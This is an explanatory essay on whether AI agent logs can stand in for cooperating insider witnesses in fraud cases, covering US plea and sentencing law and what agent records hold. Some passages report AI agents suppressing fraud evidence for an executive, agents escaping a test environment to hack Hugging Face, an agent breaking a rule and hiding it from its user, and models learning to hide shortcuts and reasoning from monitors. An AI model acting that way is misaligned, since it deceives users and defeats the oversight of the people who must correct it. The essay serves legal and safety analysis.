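# Digital records of AI agent activity as a substitute for insider testimony

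## The claim that an AI agent's logs can replace an accomplice who talks

An artificial intelligence (AI) agent carries out multi-step tasks by using software tools, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. An agent given a goal in ordinary language can search files, fill in forms, send email and move money, checking its results as it goes, without a person operating it. Companies use agents for clerical work that employees used to do. A company that breaks the law can do the same, and then fewer people know about the crime. Prosecutors have long relied on testimony from such insiders, for example a bookkeeper who took part in a fraud. They cannot offer an agent a shorter sentence in exchange for testimony, but the agent may leave a detailed digital record, and the question is how far that record can replace an insider's testimony.

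An agent's principal is the person or organisation whose instructions it acts on. The provider is the company that runs the underlying model, and the agent's work passes through its servers. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) points out that an agent, unlike an employee, has at least two masters: the user, and the company that produced it, which can monitor both its behaviour and its internal operation. This matters for evidence because a company with no part in the scheme may hold a record of what happened.

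An agent log is the stored record of an agent's instructions, reasoning text, tool calls, results and messages. Reasoning text is what a model writes to work out what to do before it acts, and a tool call is a command the agent sends to another program. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to log all of this, including the plans an agent considered and rejected, but real logs may hold much less.

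In a hypothetical case, the owner of a medical billing firm, which sends claims to insurers on behalf of doctors' practices, decides to bill short visits as long ones and to add some visits that never took place. A few years ago the owner would have needed three clerks to enter the claims. Now the owner gives the job to an AI agent, which submits false claims for 14 months. A clerk who knew about the fraud would have been an accomplice, someone legally responsible for helping another person commit a crime, while one who only noticed something odd would still have been an insider who could tell an investigator about it.

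### Helpers with nothing to gain by talking

*Law-Following AI*, a 2025 law review article by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, clearly states the worry about lost witnesses. It compares two kinds of loyal agent. One refuses illegal instructions. The other, called an AI henchman, avoids a crime only where the risk to its principal outweighs the gain. Criminals would want henchmen for the same reasons anyone wants agents, such as cost and speed, but the article also lists advantages specific to crime. Because henchmen lack selfish incentives, they would be less likely than human helpers to betray a principal to the authorities, for example in exchange for a plea bargain. They could also have erasable memory, which would leave law enforcement with less evidence. The article cites ChatGPT's temporary chats, which OpenAI deletes after thirty days, to support this point.

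The same passage adds that henchmen would be willing to destroy or fabricate evidence and might hide their lawbreaking even from the principal, who could then plausibly deny knowing about it. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a shorter piece on government, observes that agents have no innate fear of punishment. It gives a hypothetical example in which tax-agency agents single out political opponents for audit and leave no record of that decision.

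These claims are about what could happen. O'Keefe and colleagues do not predict that overall lawbreaking will rise, since that depends on how companies design agents and what governments require. For private misuse, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan accept that law enforcement and civil suits can probably provide a significant check. But that check depends on enforcement still working when the helpers are software, which is the point at issue.

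Some experimental evidence suggests that AI agents can act as accomplices. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) placed agents in a simulated company whose chief executive wanted incriminating messages deleted. Most of the 16 models tested suppressed evidence of fraud. Others refused, or tried to summon help for an employee who seemed to be in danger. A staged scenario cannot show how often agents behave this way in real firms. But in the responses that the study classes as explicitly illegal, the agent reasoned openly about the evidence before suppressing it, and so produced new text about the crime.

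The records argument is based on that kind of text. According to this argument, an agent will not trade testimony for leniency, but its work will leave a substantial record.

### Where the argument comes from

An older version of this claim concerns hiring and lending decisions. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) start by explaining that discrimination by people is hard to prove because people lie about their reasons and often do not know them. They imagine a real estate company that hires few women and cites work experience. The plaintiff's lawyers question the managers on the stand and learn nothing decisive.

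If the company had used an algorithm to rank applicants, the lawyers could have demanded the ranking rule, the data behind it and the goal its designers set. Their experts could then have changed an applicant's sex in the input, kept everything else the same and checked whether the ranking changed, a test no one can run on a manager's mind. Even if the ranking did not change, they might have found that the designers had chosen to predict first-year sales, which put women at a disadvantage, when sales over two years would have served the company about as well.

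According to the paper, these benefits arise only if the law requires firms to store every component of the algorithm, including training data, and to open it to examination; without such safeguards, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now.

Arguments about ranking algorithms do not carry over easily to billing agents. An expert can rerun a stored ranking rule as often as necessary, but fraud is a series of past events, and rerunning a billing agent would not establish what it did at the time. Fraud may also go unnoticed by the insurer that pays a false claim, whereas a rejected applicant knows of the rejection. And fraud requires a guilty state of mind, while American discrimination law sometimes prohibits a practice for its effects alone.

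Several authors have since made parts of the argument about AI agents directly. Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) is the most general. Kolt writes that developers can design agents to produce detailed records automatically, which in some respects makes their actions easier to follow than those of human agents. Developers can also read an agent's intermediate reasoning steps, or "internal monologue". Kolt draws here on work about machine accidents, including Casey's *Robot Ipsa Loquitur* (2020), which argues that modern machines' data logs are detailed enough for courts to infer who was at fault. Kolt cautions, however, that the monologue may not reflect how the agent reached its decision, that agents work too fast and at too large a scale for ordinary monitoring, and that people outside the leading companies see little of how the systems work.

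Riper (2026) writes in *Agentic AI as Evidence* that, midway through a case, fraud investigators would normally interview employees who changed accounting entries or approved invoices on a superior's orders and bear little blame themselves. Where agents have taken over such jobs, Riper says, they leave records, made at the time, of what they were authorised to do, what they did and what information they relied on. Riper would question the agent only to find those records, because its answers may include inventions or after-the-fact rationalisations.

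*The Agents That Hacked Hugging Face Left Notes for Each Other*, by the law firm Steptoe, recounts how OpenAI's agents, stuck on impossible tasks during training, built a message board, escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 agent actions from its logs. One agent had written that the exploit was outside its intended scope, that its peers were doing it anyway and that it should continue. Steptoe considers notes like these more direct evidence of knowledge and intent than the calendars, drafts and emails from which litigants usually infer them.

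None of these authors goes so far as to conclude that society can lose its insiders at no cost to enforcement.

### The five premises

That conclusion follows only if all of these hold:

1. Some system records the agent's work.
2. Investigators learn that there is something to look for.
3. The record survives until they ask for it.
4. The state can lawfully obtain it.
5. The record proves what an insider would prove, including intent.

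Logs need not be perfect to match clerks as a source of evidence, because clerks keep quiet, forget and lie. To use invented figures, if each of the five steps has a 90% chance of success, given success at the steps before it, the probability of getting a case from the logs is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. If each of three clerks independently has a 25% chance of coming forward with a usable account, the probability that at least one does so is nearly the same, at 1 − 0.75³, or about 0.58. But if one of the five steps works only half the time, the probability for the logs falls to about 0.33. Real clerks also don't decide independently, since each has more reason to talk if they suspect that another will.

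The argument requires a complete record. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) analyses the case in which an audited party writes its own log and may omit actions but never invents them. If an agent does something forbidden and leaves it out, its log can be identical to that of an agent that behaved properly, and no sound rule based only on the log can distinguish them. The remedy is a second record that the audited party cannot alter. In the billing case, the insurer's file of incoming claims would serve as that record for the submissions, but it would contain nothing about the owner's instructions.

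Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* reports that attackers who use cloud-based models leave prompt logs on the machines where they run their tools. Talos attributes this partly to the attackers' mistakes, so careful attackers are presumably harder to find. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes a user who runs an openly available model that requires no account and whose agent carries no identifier. Such a user may leave no trail.

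A clerk can report a fraud unprompted, but a log reveals nothing until someone has a reason to open it. Logs can therefore replace insiders only if something else leads investigators to the firm about as often and as early as insiders did. The best-known uses of AI records in criminal cases do not test this. Eric Levenson of CNN reported in 2026 that Florida prosecutors had cited a murder suspect's alleged questions to ChatGPT about disposing of a body, and that similar records had featured in an arson case and another murder trial. In the Florida case, two students had gone missing, which raised far more alarm than fourteen months of slightly inflated medical bills would.

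The record has to survive unaltered from the act until someone requests it. By the time the billing scheme ends, its first entries are already 14 months old, and the investigation may not have begun. The people with the most to lose may also control the storage. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026), a proposed design for investigating groups of agents, assumes that "the record is produced by the suspects". This refers to agents that anticipate an investigation and logging systems that collude with them, but it applies equally to the billing firm's owner. Cryptographic seals can prove that nobody changed the remaining entries, but not that every entry is there. The design therefore has operators publish a signed statement of what the system will record before it starts, so that a court can later distinguish evidence that has gone missing from evidence that nobody arranged to keep.

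To use a log, investigators must identify who holds it, compel that party to produce it and connect the account to a person. AI platforms often store conversations, and Tech Policy Press' *When Conversations With AI Become Evidence* notes that the authorities can obtain them by subpoena or warrant and that opponents in a lawsuit can obtain them in discovery. These legal steps are unnecessary when a witness is willing to talk. If a principal works through a shell company, even a full log may be under a name that investigators can't trace to that person.

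Criminal liability generally requires a wrongful act and a culpable state of mind, according to an article in Just Security, and in the billing case the owner's state of mind is what counts. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) argues that existing doctrines already attribute an agent's conduct to identifiable human principals, and that courts have always inferred intent rather than observed it. This helps the records argument, since a log can support an inference as well as an email can. How much it supports depends on what the owner typed. An instruction to bill every ten-minute visit as a forty-minute one is close to a confession. But suppose the owner asked the agent to bring revenue per visit up to the regional average, and the agent worked out for itself that false codes would do it. The log would then contain many of the agent's reasons and almost nothing about what the owner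 knew. A clerk might have told the owner that the codes were wrong, and could tell a jury what the owner answered.

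## What cooperating insiders give investigators, and how reliable they are

A clerk who could tell a jury what the owner answered has probably broken the law too, so has good reason to stay silent. American prosecutors deal with this by offering lower sentences, and sometimes no charges, to insiders who help convict someone else. An insider who accepts such an offer is called a cooperating witness.

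### From the first interview to the sentence

Suppose federal agents are asking questions about the billing firm, and one of its clerks has hired a lawyer. The lawyer gives the prosecutor a rough idea of what the clerk could say. If it sounds useful, the clerk comes in for an interview called a proffer, under a short letter that lawyers nickname "queen for a day". A typical letter stops prosecutors from using the clerk's statements in their main case against the clerk, but lets them follow up leads and quote the statements if the clerk later testifies to something different. This protection is limited, because if the clerk mentions a second bank account and the talks then fail, prosecutors can subpoena the account's records and use them.

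The interview also lets prosecutors check the clerk's story against documents they already have. Prosecutors generally expect a full confession, including crimes they have not asked about, since defence lawyers will bring those up in front of the jury.

If prosecutors believe the clerk, the two sides sign a plea agreement. The clerk pleads guilty and promises to hand over documents, answer questions and testify. The government promises to seek a lower sentence if the help proves substantial. A few witnesses negotiate immunity instead and never face charges. The others are usually sentenced after they testify, so that they still risk losing the chance of a lower sentence while on the stand.

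The federal Sentencing Guidelines recommend a range of months for each case, and section 5K1.1 is the basic tool for lowering a cooperating defendant's sentence. The prosecutor files a motion stating that the defendant gave substantial assistance in investigating or prosecuting another person. Under wording in force since November 1, 2025, a sentence below the range "may be appropriate" in such a case, according to the National Law Review's *2025 Update to the U.S. Sentencing Guidelines* (2025). The old text said the court "may depart" from the guidelines, and the drafters did not expect the new wording to change outcomes.

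Some statutes also set a minimum sentence, and a 5K1.1 motion alone does not let the judge go below it. In an example from the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Annotated 2025 Chapter 5* (2025), a defendant has a guideline range of 41 to 51 months but a statutory minimum of 60, so the guideline sentence is 60 months. To go below 60 for cooperation, the judge needs a government motion under 18 U.S.C. 3553(e), a power Justice Souter described in the Supreme Court's 1992 decision *Wade v. United States*. For a premeditated killing that carries mandatory life imprisonment, the Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025) allows a shorter term only on such a motion.

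Insiders can also cooperate after sentencing. Rule 35 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure lets the government ask for a reduced sentence within one year of sentencing, or later in limited situations, for example if the prisoner did not learn the information until a year or more after sentencing. The U.S. Sentencing Commission notes that courts have sometimes reduced life sentences to a term of years this way, and that a prisoner who already received a 5K1.1 reduction can get another for different help.

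All of these reductions depend on the prosecutor choosing to file a motion. Dallas Justice, a law firm's website, contrasts them with the "safety valve", which rewards some defendants for being honest about their own conduct and needs no motion. In a 1995 Fifth Circuit case, the defendant, Underwood, had signed an agreement that left the decision to the government's sole discretion. The government decided not to file, and the trial judge refused to enforce the bargain. Under *Wade*, courts can step in if prosecutors refuse for an unconstitutional reason such as race or religion, but that is hard to show. A cooperating witness therefore has to help before the prosecutor decides whether the help was good enough.

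The judge sets the size of the reduction. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Substantial Assistance to Authorities* (2005) first lists how significant and useful the help was, taking the government's view into account. The other factors are whether the information was truthful and complete, the nature and extent of the help, any danger to the defendant or the defendant's family, and how early the help came. Judges must give reasons, but the commentary has allowed them to do so under seal for the defendant's safety.

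### How common the bargain is

Few of these cases reach a jury. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guilty Pleas and Trials in Each Circuit and District*, federal courts sentenced 66,662 people in fiscal year 2025, and 97.7% of them had pleaded guilty. Only 186 of the 5,080 people sentenced for fraud, theft or embezzlement had gone to trial. These figures exclude people whom juries acquitted. Many cooperating witnesses presumably never testify, because the person they would have testified against pleads guilty too.

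The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentence Imposed Relative to the Guideline Range* shows that 5,423 sentences in the same year, or 8.2% of the total, were below the guideline range because of substantial assistance. The Commission's *Quarterly Data Report* (2026) has preliminary figures for the following six months.

| Type of crime | Pleaded guilty, FY2025 | Reduced for substantial assistance, FY2025 | Average reduction, FY2025 | Reduced for substantial assistance, October 2025 to March 2026 |
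|---|---|---|---|---|
| All federal crimes | 97.7% | 8.2% | 56.0% | 7.1% |
| Fraud, theft, embezzlement | 96.3% | 13.8% | 68.9% | 13.5% |
| Drug trafficking | 97.9% | 19.5% | 51.5% | 18.2% |
| Bribery and corruption | 90.0% | 28.7% | 75.4% | 44.1% |
| Immigration | 99.7% | 0.8% | 49.5% | 0.5% |

The overall rate is a poor guide to crimes that people commit in groups. Immigration cases made up 38% of the total in fiscal year 2025 and almost never involved a reduction for cooperation. Without them, the rate is 12.7%. The latest bribery figure is based on only 136 cases, but the rate was already high the year before, which makes sense for a crime that normally has at least two participants and few other witnesses.

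In fraud cases, the average reduction was 31 months, which left an average sentence of 16 months. Cooperation may not account for all of that reduction. In the newest data, judges also gave some other reason in 1,259 of the 2,284 cases with a substantial-assistance reduction.

These counts miss some cooperation. In fiscal year 2025, judges cited cooperation without a 5K1.1 motion 708 times as a reason for a lower sentence. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Distribution of Sentenced Individuals by Type of Resentencing* separately lists reductions for cooperation made after sentencing, which accounted for 6.8% of 11,040 resentencings in fiscal year 2024, or about 750. Witnesses with full immunity don't appear in sentencing data.

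The use of substantial-assistance reductions also varies a lot by place. In fiscal year 2025, 35.7% of defendants in North Dakota got one, compared with 0.4% in South Dakota. Local prosecutors' habits are a more likely explanation for this gap than differences in what defendants know about their accomplices, and some offices may reward cooperation through the choice of charges instead. Nationally, the rate has fallen from 11.1% in 2016. Growth in immigration cases explains part of the recent decline, but the number of defendants who got the reduction also fell, from 6,099 in 2024 to 5,423 in 2025.

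German law relies less on bargains with prosecutors. Section 46b of the German Criminal Code, added in 2009, allows a court to lower the sentence of an offender who reveals what they know about a serious crime connected with their own. The offender has to speak before the court admits the charges for trial, and people who lie to get the reduction face higher penalties. The rule covers only offenders whose own crime carries a raised minimum sentence, so a junior clerk might not qualify. German prosecutors can tell a suspect about the rule, but they have no equivalent of the 5K1.1 motion to offer in return.

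### What an insider supplies

Insiders give investigators more than testimony, and an agent log is a better substitute for some of what they provide than for the rest.

Sometimes an insider's tip starts an investigation, which a log cannot do by itself, and governments pay for certain tips of this kind. But most cooperating witnesses start helping after investigators have arrived, and the sentencing figures above mainly reflect that later help.

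Once an investigation is under way, an insider can save months of searching. A clerk may know that the owner keeps the true appointment book at home, or which of forty bank accounts matters, and a judge may issue a search warrant based on that knowledge. An AI agent's log could guide a search as well or better, because the tool calls in a complete log list the files the agent opened and the accounts it used, without relying on anyone's memory. But the log would not lead investigators to a paper book that the agent never handled.

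Documents also need explaining. A false claim for a forty-minute visit looks exactly like a true one. The clerk can explain that "adj." in a spreadsheet meant an invented visit, not an ordinary adjustment. If an agent made the entries, its reasoning text may contain the same explanation. But if the owner made them before the agent started work, the agent may have read "adj." as "adjustment", and its log would repeat the mistake.

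Prosecutors often most want evidence of what other people knew. Bernard Ebbers, chief executive of the telecommunications company WorldCom, argued at his 2005 trial that he had not known about false accounting entries worth billions of dollars. He seldom used email. Scott Sullivan, the finance chief, had pleaded guilty and testified that he had told Ebbers the entries were improper. The defence attacked Sullivan as an admitted liar with a deal to protect, but the jury convicted Ebbers. He was sentenced to 25 years in prison, and Sullivan to five. Prosecutors could use the accounts to prove that the entries were false, but they needed someone who had been in the conversations to describe what Ebbers had heard. An agent log would help in such a case only if the executive had typed instructions to the agent or received its warnings.

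An insider can also create new evidence. In the early 1990s, Mark Whitacre, an executive at the food company Archer Daniels Midland, secretly recorded meetings for the FBI at which competitors fixed the price of lysine, an animal feed additive. The company pleaded guilty in 1996 and paid a $100 million fine. The recordings were valuable because jurors did not have to take Whitacre's word for what the others had said. His word was open to doubt because he had been stealing millions of dollars from his employer while he worked with the FBI, a crime for which he went to prison. No log can substitute for this kind of help. Investigators might get permission to watch an agent's messages as they arrive, but they could not ask it to meet the owner in person and steer the conversation towards the false claims.

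Accomplices also have to worry that one of them will talk, and that worry may prevent some schemes or end them early. Cartel enforcement offers some evidence of this. Since 1993 the US Justice Department has promised not to prosecute the first company that reports a cartel and meets its conditions. By the department's account, applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month. The old policy had left more to prosecutors' discretion, and the new one set off a race to confess because the second company could not get the same deal. Fines and other things also changed in those years, so the policy may not explain the whole increase. An owner who replaces human helpers with AI agents may still fear the agents' logs, but no longer has to worry that one helper will rush to confess before another does.

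### The cost of paying witnesses in leniency

A witness who expects a lower sentence for useful information has a reason to exaggerate. A clerk can report the owner's vague remark as an order, or blame the owner for the clerk's own idea. Prosecutors may not notice if the embellished version fits what they already suspect. The incentive is stronger because the witness testifies before knowing the reward, and the prosecutors trying to win the case decide whether to request it.

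In *Snitching, Lies and Computer Crashes* (2010), Swanner, Beike and Cole tested whether incentives produce more true or more false statements, using two laboratory studies with 332 students. In the second, a computer appeared to crash, and a partner who secretly worked for the researchers either admitted or denied causing it. An interrogator then pressed the student to confirm that the partner had confessed. Offering an incentive led more students to do so only when the partner had denied it, so the additional statements were false. The students had far less at stake than an insider facing prison, but the result casts doubt on the assumption that leniency mostly gets people who know the truth to talk.

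American law allows prosecutors to offer leniency in exchange for testimony, but requires them to disclose the deal. In *Giglio v. United States* (1972), the prosecution's main witness was Robert Taliento, a bank teller who had helped Giglio forge money orders. Taliento told the jury that nobody had promised him anything, but one prosecutor had promised not to charge him if he testified. The prosecutor who tried the case did not know about the promise. The Supreme Court ordered a new trial. It held that the government was responsible for the promise whichever prosecutor had made it, and that the jury was entitled to know about it because the case depended almost entirely on Taliento's testimony. Prosecutors now routinely give the defence plea agreements and other material that could damage a witness's credibility, such as earlier lies. The rule works only if the promise leaves some trace,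 and a hint that a helpful witness will be treated well may never be written down.

Corroboration, meaning independent evidence that supports the witness, is not always required. A federal jury may convict on an accomplice's word alone if it believes the accomplice, although judges commonly warn jurors to treat such testimony with caution. Some states, including California, New York and Texas, require other evidence connecting the defendant to the crime. Federal prosecutors usually look for corroboration anyway because it makes a conviction more likely. In fraud cases they often find it, since bank statements can show whether a payment described by a clerk was actually made.

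When those checks fail, informant testimony can contribute to wrongful convictions. Brandon Garrett's *Convicting the Innocent* (2011) examined the trials of the first 250 people cleared by DNA testing in the United States and found informant testimony in 52 (21%). *The Snitch System* (2004), from Northwestern University's Center on Wrongful Convictions, examined the cases of 111 people released from death row since the 1970s and found false informant testimony in 51 (46%).

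These percentages give the share of known wrongful convictions that involved informants. They can't be read as error rates, because the risk of relying on a given informant also depends on how many informants told the truth, which nobody has counted. Both samples consist mainly of murder and rape cases, and many of the informants were cellmates who claimed to have heard a confession and had never been insiders. A bookkeeper who can point to the altered invoices is a better witness than such a cellmate. But false accusations by accomplices may go uncorrected more often in business cases, because DNA can hardly ever clear someone of fraud as it can of rape.

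In *The Effects of Accomplice Witnesses and Jailhouse Informants on Jury Decision Making*, Neuschatz, Lawson and colleagues (2008) tested whether jurors' verdicts change when they learn that a witness is rewarded for testifying. In two experiments, mock jurors read a trial transcript in which an accomplice, a cellmate or an ordinary member of the public reported that the defendant had confessed. Half of these versions disclosed that the witness was getting something in return. A further version had no such witness. Mock jurors convicted significantly more often when a witness reported a confession, but learning about the incentive did not change their verdicts. In the second experiment, they mostly attributed the testimony of accomplices and cellmates to personal motives and gave little weight to the witness's situation.

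*Giglio* rests on the idea that jurors who know about a witness's deal will take it into account, and in these experiments they did not. The participants only read a transcript, whereas real jurors deliberate and may watch a skilled lawyer question a witness about a plea agreement for a day. Still, this finding is the best point in favour of the records argument, because an agent log written during the fraud, before anyone was negotiating over a sentence, is free of the error that a deal can introduce, even if it has others.

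### One talker against four steps

The owner of the billing firm may care less about the quality of any one witness than about the number of potential witnesses. Suppose a scheme needs eight accomplices and each has a 10% chance of talking, independently of the others. The chance that all eight stay silent is 0.9⁸, or 43%, so the chance that at least one talks is 57%.

Now suppose an agent does the work of all eight. Its log has to pass the first four steps of the records argument, this time with unequal odds: the log exists (90%), investigators have a reason to look for it (60%), it survives until they look (80%), and they manage to obtain it (90%). The chance of all four is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 39%. All of these inputs are invented. On these numbers, the log gives investigators a somewhat lower chance of getting evidence than five accomplices would. Neither figure accounts for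 whether the evidence would persuade a jury.

Several copies of the log would help. If three separate parties each hold one, and each copy has the same 72% chance of surviving and reaching investigators, the chance of getting at least one copy is about 98%, and the overall figure rises to 53%. More copies can't raise it above 54%, because they don't change the 10% chance that no log exists or the 40% chance that nobody has a reason to look. The copies would also have to be independent, which they aren't if one administrator's password gives access to all three.

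The eight accomplices would not decide independently either. In the fraud averages above, a cooperating defendant gets 16 months and would have faced about 47 without the reduction. An accomplice who cares only about months in prison, and expects to be convicted only if someone else talks, does better by staying silent while the chance of someone else talking is below 16/47, or about 34%. If each of the seven others has a 10% chance of talking, that chance is already 52%. An accomplice who works this out should go to the prosecutor first, and so should the rest, which would push the true chance that at least one of the eight talks well above 57%. Loyalty, threats or a shared bonus could instead keep all eight silent and push it far below 57%.

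The comparison also depends on when people talk. The 57% assumes that an accomplice might come forward unprompted. If all eight stayed silent until investigators arrived, their testimony would depend on the same 60% chance of an investigation as the log does. The figure for the accomplices would then fall to 0.6 × 0.57, or 34%, below the 39% for a single log.

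## What the record of an AI agent contains and what it leaves out

The 90% chance that a log exists was an invented figure, and the real one depends on how people set up their agents. At least a temporary record is likely, because a language model keeps no memory of one step when it starts the next. Whenever the agent needs a decision, the program running the agent sends the model the instructions, the earlier messages and the results so far, then adds the model's reply to the end of this text. If the text gets too long, the program may replace the older parts with a summary, and it can delete the whole text when the job is done.

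The records a company chooses to keep may contain much less. OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for recording what software does, includes conventions for AI agents. In the 2025 version, the basic record of a tool call gave the tool's name, the time and any error. The instructions, the messages and the content of each call were optional, partly because they can include private data. If the billing firm kept only the basic records, they would show that its agent used the claims tool 200 times in a day, but not what it claimed.

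Riper cites a report that more than half of companies admit they lack monitoring and security controls over their agents, so many may not have even a basic record of what those agents did. The law does little to require such records. California, New York and Illinois require developers of the most advanced models to report certain safety incidents, but LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that these laws do not specify what evidence developers must keep. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically, but its list of high-risk uses probably does not cover an ordinary billing agent.

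Records can also be incomplete when nobody is hiding a crime. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) describes a case in which an expert witness's team used AI prompts to choose which documents she would review. The judge held that the prompts were part of the basis for her opinions, and the other side is entitled to see that basis. Nobody had kept a complete record of the prompts, even though the team was working on a lawsuit at the time.

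### The layers of a log and where copies may be

Even a full record is rarely in one place. Riper describes evidence about agents as spread across configuration files, prompts, logs and outputs. The billing firm's record would have seven layers.

| Layer | What it holds in the billing case | Where copies may be |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | The agent's job, tools and limits | The firm, the provider, the vendor that set up the agent |
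| Principal's messages | What the owner typed, and when | The owner's phone or laptop, the firm, the provider |
| Reasoning text | The agent's notes on which code to use | The provider, with perhaps only a summary at the firm |
| Tool calls and results | Visit notes opened, claims sent, replies received | The firm, the provider, the doctor's practice, the insurer |
| Memory files | Notes the agent saved for later sessions | The firm or the provider |
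| Messages between agents | Details passed to an agent that tracks payments | The firm, each agent's provider |
| Account and payment data | Who opened the account, logins, money received | The provider, the bank, the card company, the insurer |

An agent's standing instructions can change during a scheme. The file on the firm's computer shows only the current wording, so unless someone saved older versions, investigators can't use it to find out what the instructions were earlier. But the program sends the instructions to the model again at every step, so if the provider still had a copy of an old request, it would contain the wording in force that day.

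The principal's own copy of the record often lacks the model's reasoning text. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (Social Science Research Council, 2025) explains that users tend to see only a sanitised summary of that reasoning. Some providers also give the customer's software an encrypted version, which the software can send back to the model but cannot read. A search of the principal's laptop might therefore find a short summary and a block of unreadable characters.

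### Local files and the provider's servers

*Airbnb v. Tillman*, a trademark case in a Kansas federal court, shows why an agent working on files in the office may leave records elsewhere too. The court's protective order limited what each side could do with the other's confidential documents. Under one clause, a party that "intends to submit" such documents to an AI tool first had to certify in writing that it could delete them, that unauthorised people could not see them and that the environment was secure.

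Alan Tillman, who was defending himself without a lawyer, kept Airbnb's files on his own hard drive and let Codex, OpenAI's agent program, open them. He argued that he had uploaded nothing. Magistrate Judge Jennifer Wieland ruled on December 2, 2026, that giving Codex access counted as submitting the files (Robinson, 2026, *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*). She barred Tillman from using AI on Airbnb's confidential material and ordered him to pay some of the company's legal expenses.

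A program like Codex can open a file on the user's computer, but the model that reads the text normally runs on the provider's servers, so the program has to send the text there. Tillman conceded that the program had reviewed an expert report. He told Airbnb that he could erase his own case folder and saved outputs, but that he "cannot independently certify the operation of provider-controlled retention or backup systems". The billing firm's owner would be unable to certify this either.

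The ruling is narrow because it interprets one clause in one order. It depended on the meaning of "submit", not on whether OpenAI still had a copy. Either side can ask the district judge to review it, and other courts don't have to follow it. The court learned how the agent worked mainly from Tillman's own deposition and emails, rather than learning about Tillman from the agent.

### One false claim, line by line

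The following log is invented. The billing firm works for a Dr. Ames. The patients' insurer pays $60 for a ten-minute visit (code 99212) and $180 for a visit of at least forty minutes (code 99215, which billing staff call "level 5").

| Time | Entry | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| March 2, 18:40 | Message from the owner's account: "Ames is still coming out too low. Level 5 from now on." | Someone using the account ordered the highest code for one doctor, without giving a reason |
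| March 2, 18:41 | Memory file saved: "Ames: bill 99215" | The agent turned one message into a lasting rule, so later false claims needed no new order |
| March 11, 09:14:02 | Tool call: open visit note, patient 2207. Result: "Seen 10 min. Ear recheck, normal." | The agent had the true length of the visit |
| March 11, 09:14:05 | Reasoning text: "Note supports 99212. Saved rule is 99215. Use 99215." | The agent apparently noticed the conflict |
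| March 11, 09:14:09 | Tool call: submit claim, patient 2207, code 99215, $180. Result: accepted, claim 4471 | The false statement, with a number that investigators can look up in the insurer's files |
| March 11, 09:14:11 | Message to the payments agent: "Expect $180 on claim 4471" | A second agent's log should contain the same claim |
| March 11, 17:30 | Daily report sent to the owner: "Ames: 19 visits at level 5. Notes support a lower code for 16." | The firm's system sent the owner a warning, which the owner may not have opened |
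| March 25, 06:00 | Bank record: $180 from the insurer for claim 4471 | The firm collected $120 too much |

Several of these lines are better evidence than a clerk's memory. A clerk who entered thousands of claims probably wouldn't remember patient 2207, but the log records that the agent sent the claim seven seconds after opening the note. The evidence against the owner is weaker. The owner could say that Ames's visits really were long and that the notes were sloppy. That would be harder to believe if login records show that the owner opened the daily report, though proving intent in court takes more than that.

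### Written reasons may not be the real ones

The line of reasoning text needs the most careful interpretation of anything in the log, even though it looks the most damning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) separates three properties of such text. It is legible if a person can follow it, has good coverage if it contains all the reasoning the model needed to reach its answer, and is faithful if it reflects the reasoning the model actually used. The billing agent's note is legible but could be unfaithful, because the model might have copied the code from the previous 18 claims and then written an explanation.

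Reasoning text can nevertheless contain information that appears nowhere else. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?*, a forum post, describes a test in which an agent built from an official tutorial received an unexpected reply from a tool. In its reasoning text, the agent identified a rule that applied and a way to obey it. It then broke the rule and hid this from the user. The agent also discussed the concealment in its reasoning text, but someone who saw only the final answer would not have known about it.

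Training can make this kind of candour less common. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way of getting a good score without doing the task as intended. A model can avoid such a penalty by not taking shortcuts, or by taking them without writing about them. Over the run, the share of the model's shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

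Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes more detail from Google's safety report. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning text, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11 to 46. In a similar run where the penalty no longer reached the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. The run was small and was not part of any production model. At the end, the reasoning still mentioned almost two thirds of the shortcuts.

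Developers who avoid that mistake may still influence the written reasoning indirectly. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warned that training a model to produce good-looking answers could also affect the reasoning before them, because the same parts of the model may help produce both.

Models are also getting better at working without written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than expected. AISI tested models on maths problems without letting them write out their working. The hardest problems that earlier models could solve this way would take a strong competition student about six minutes. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report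 on the work, GPT-6 Astra solved some that would take such a student about 40 minutes.

Recent models could also leave specified content out of their reasoning more reliably when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not measure how often this happens in ordinary use. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better unwritten reasoning to better base models, meaning models that predict text more accurately before further training. OpenAI describes its measures as imperfect proxies but expects monitoring through written reasoning to get harder as models become more capable.

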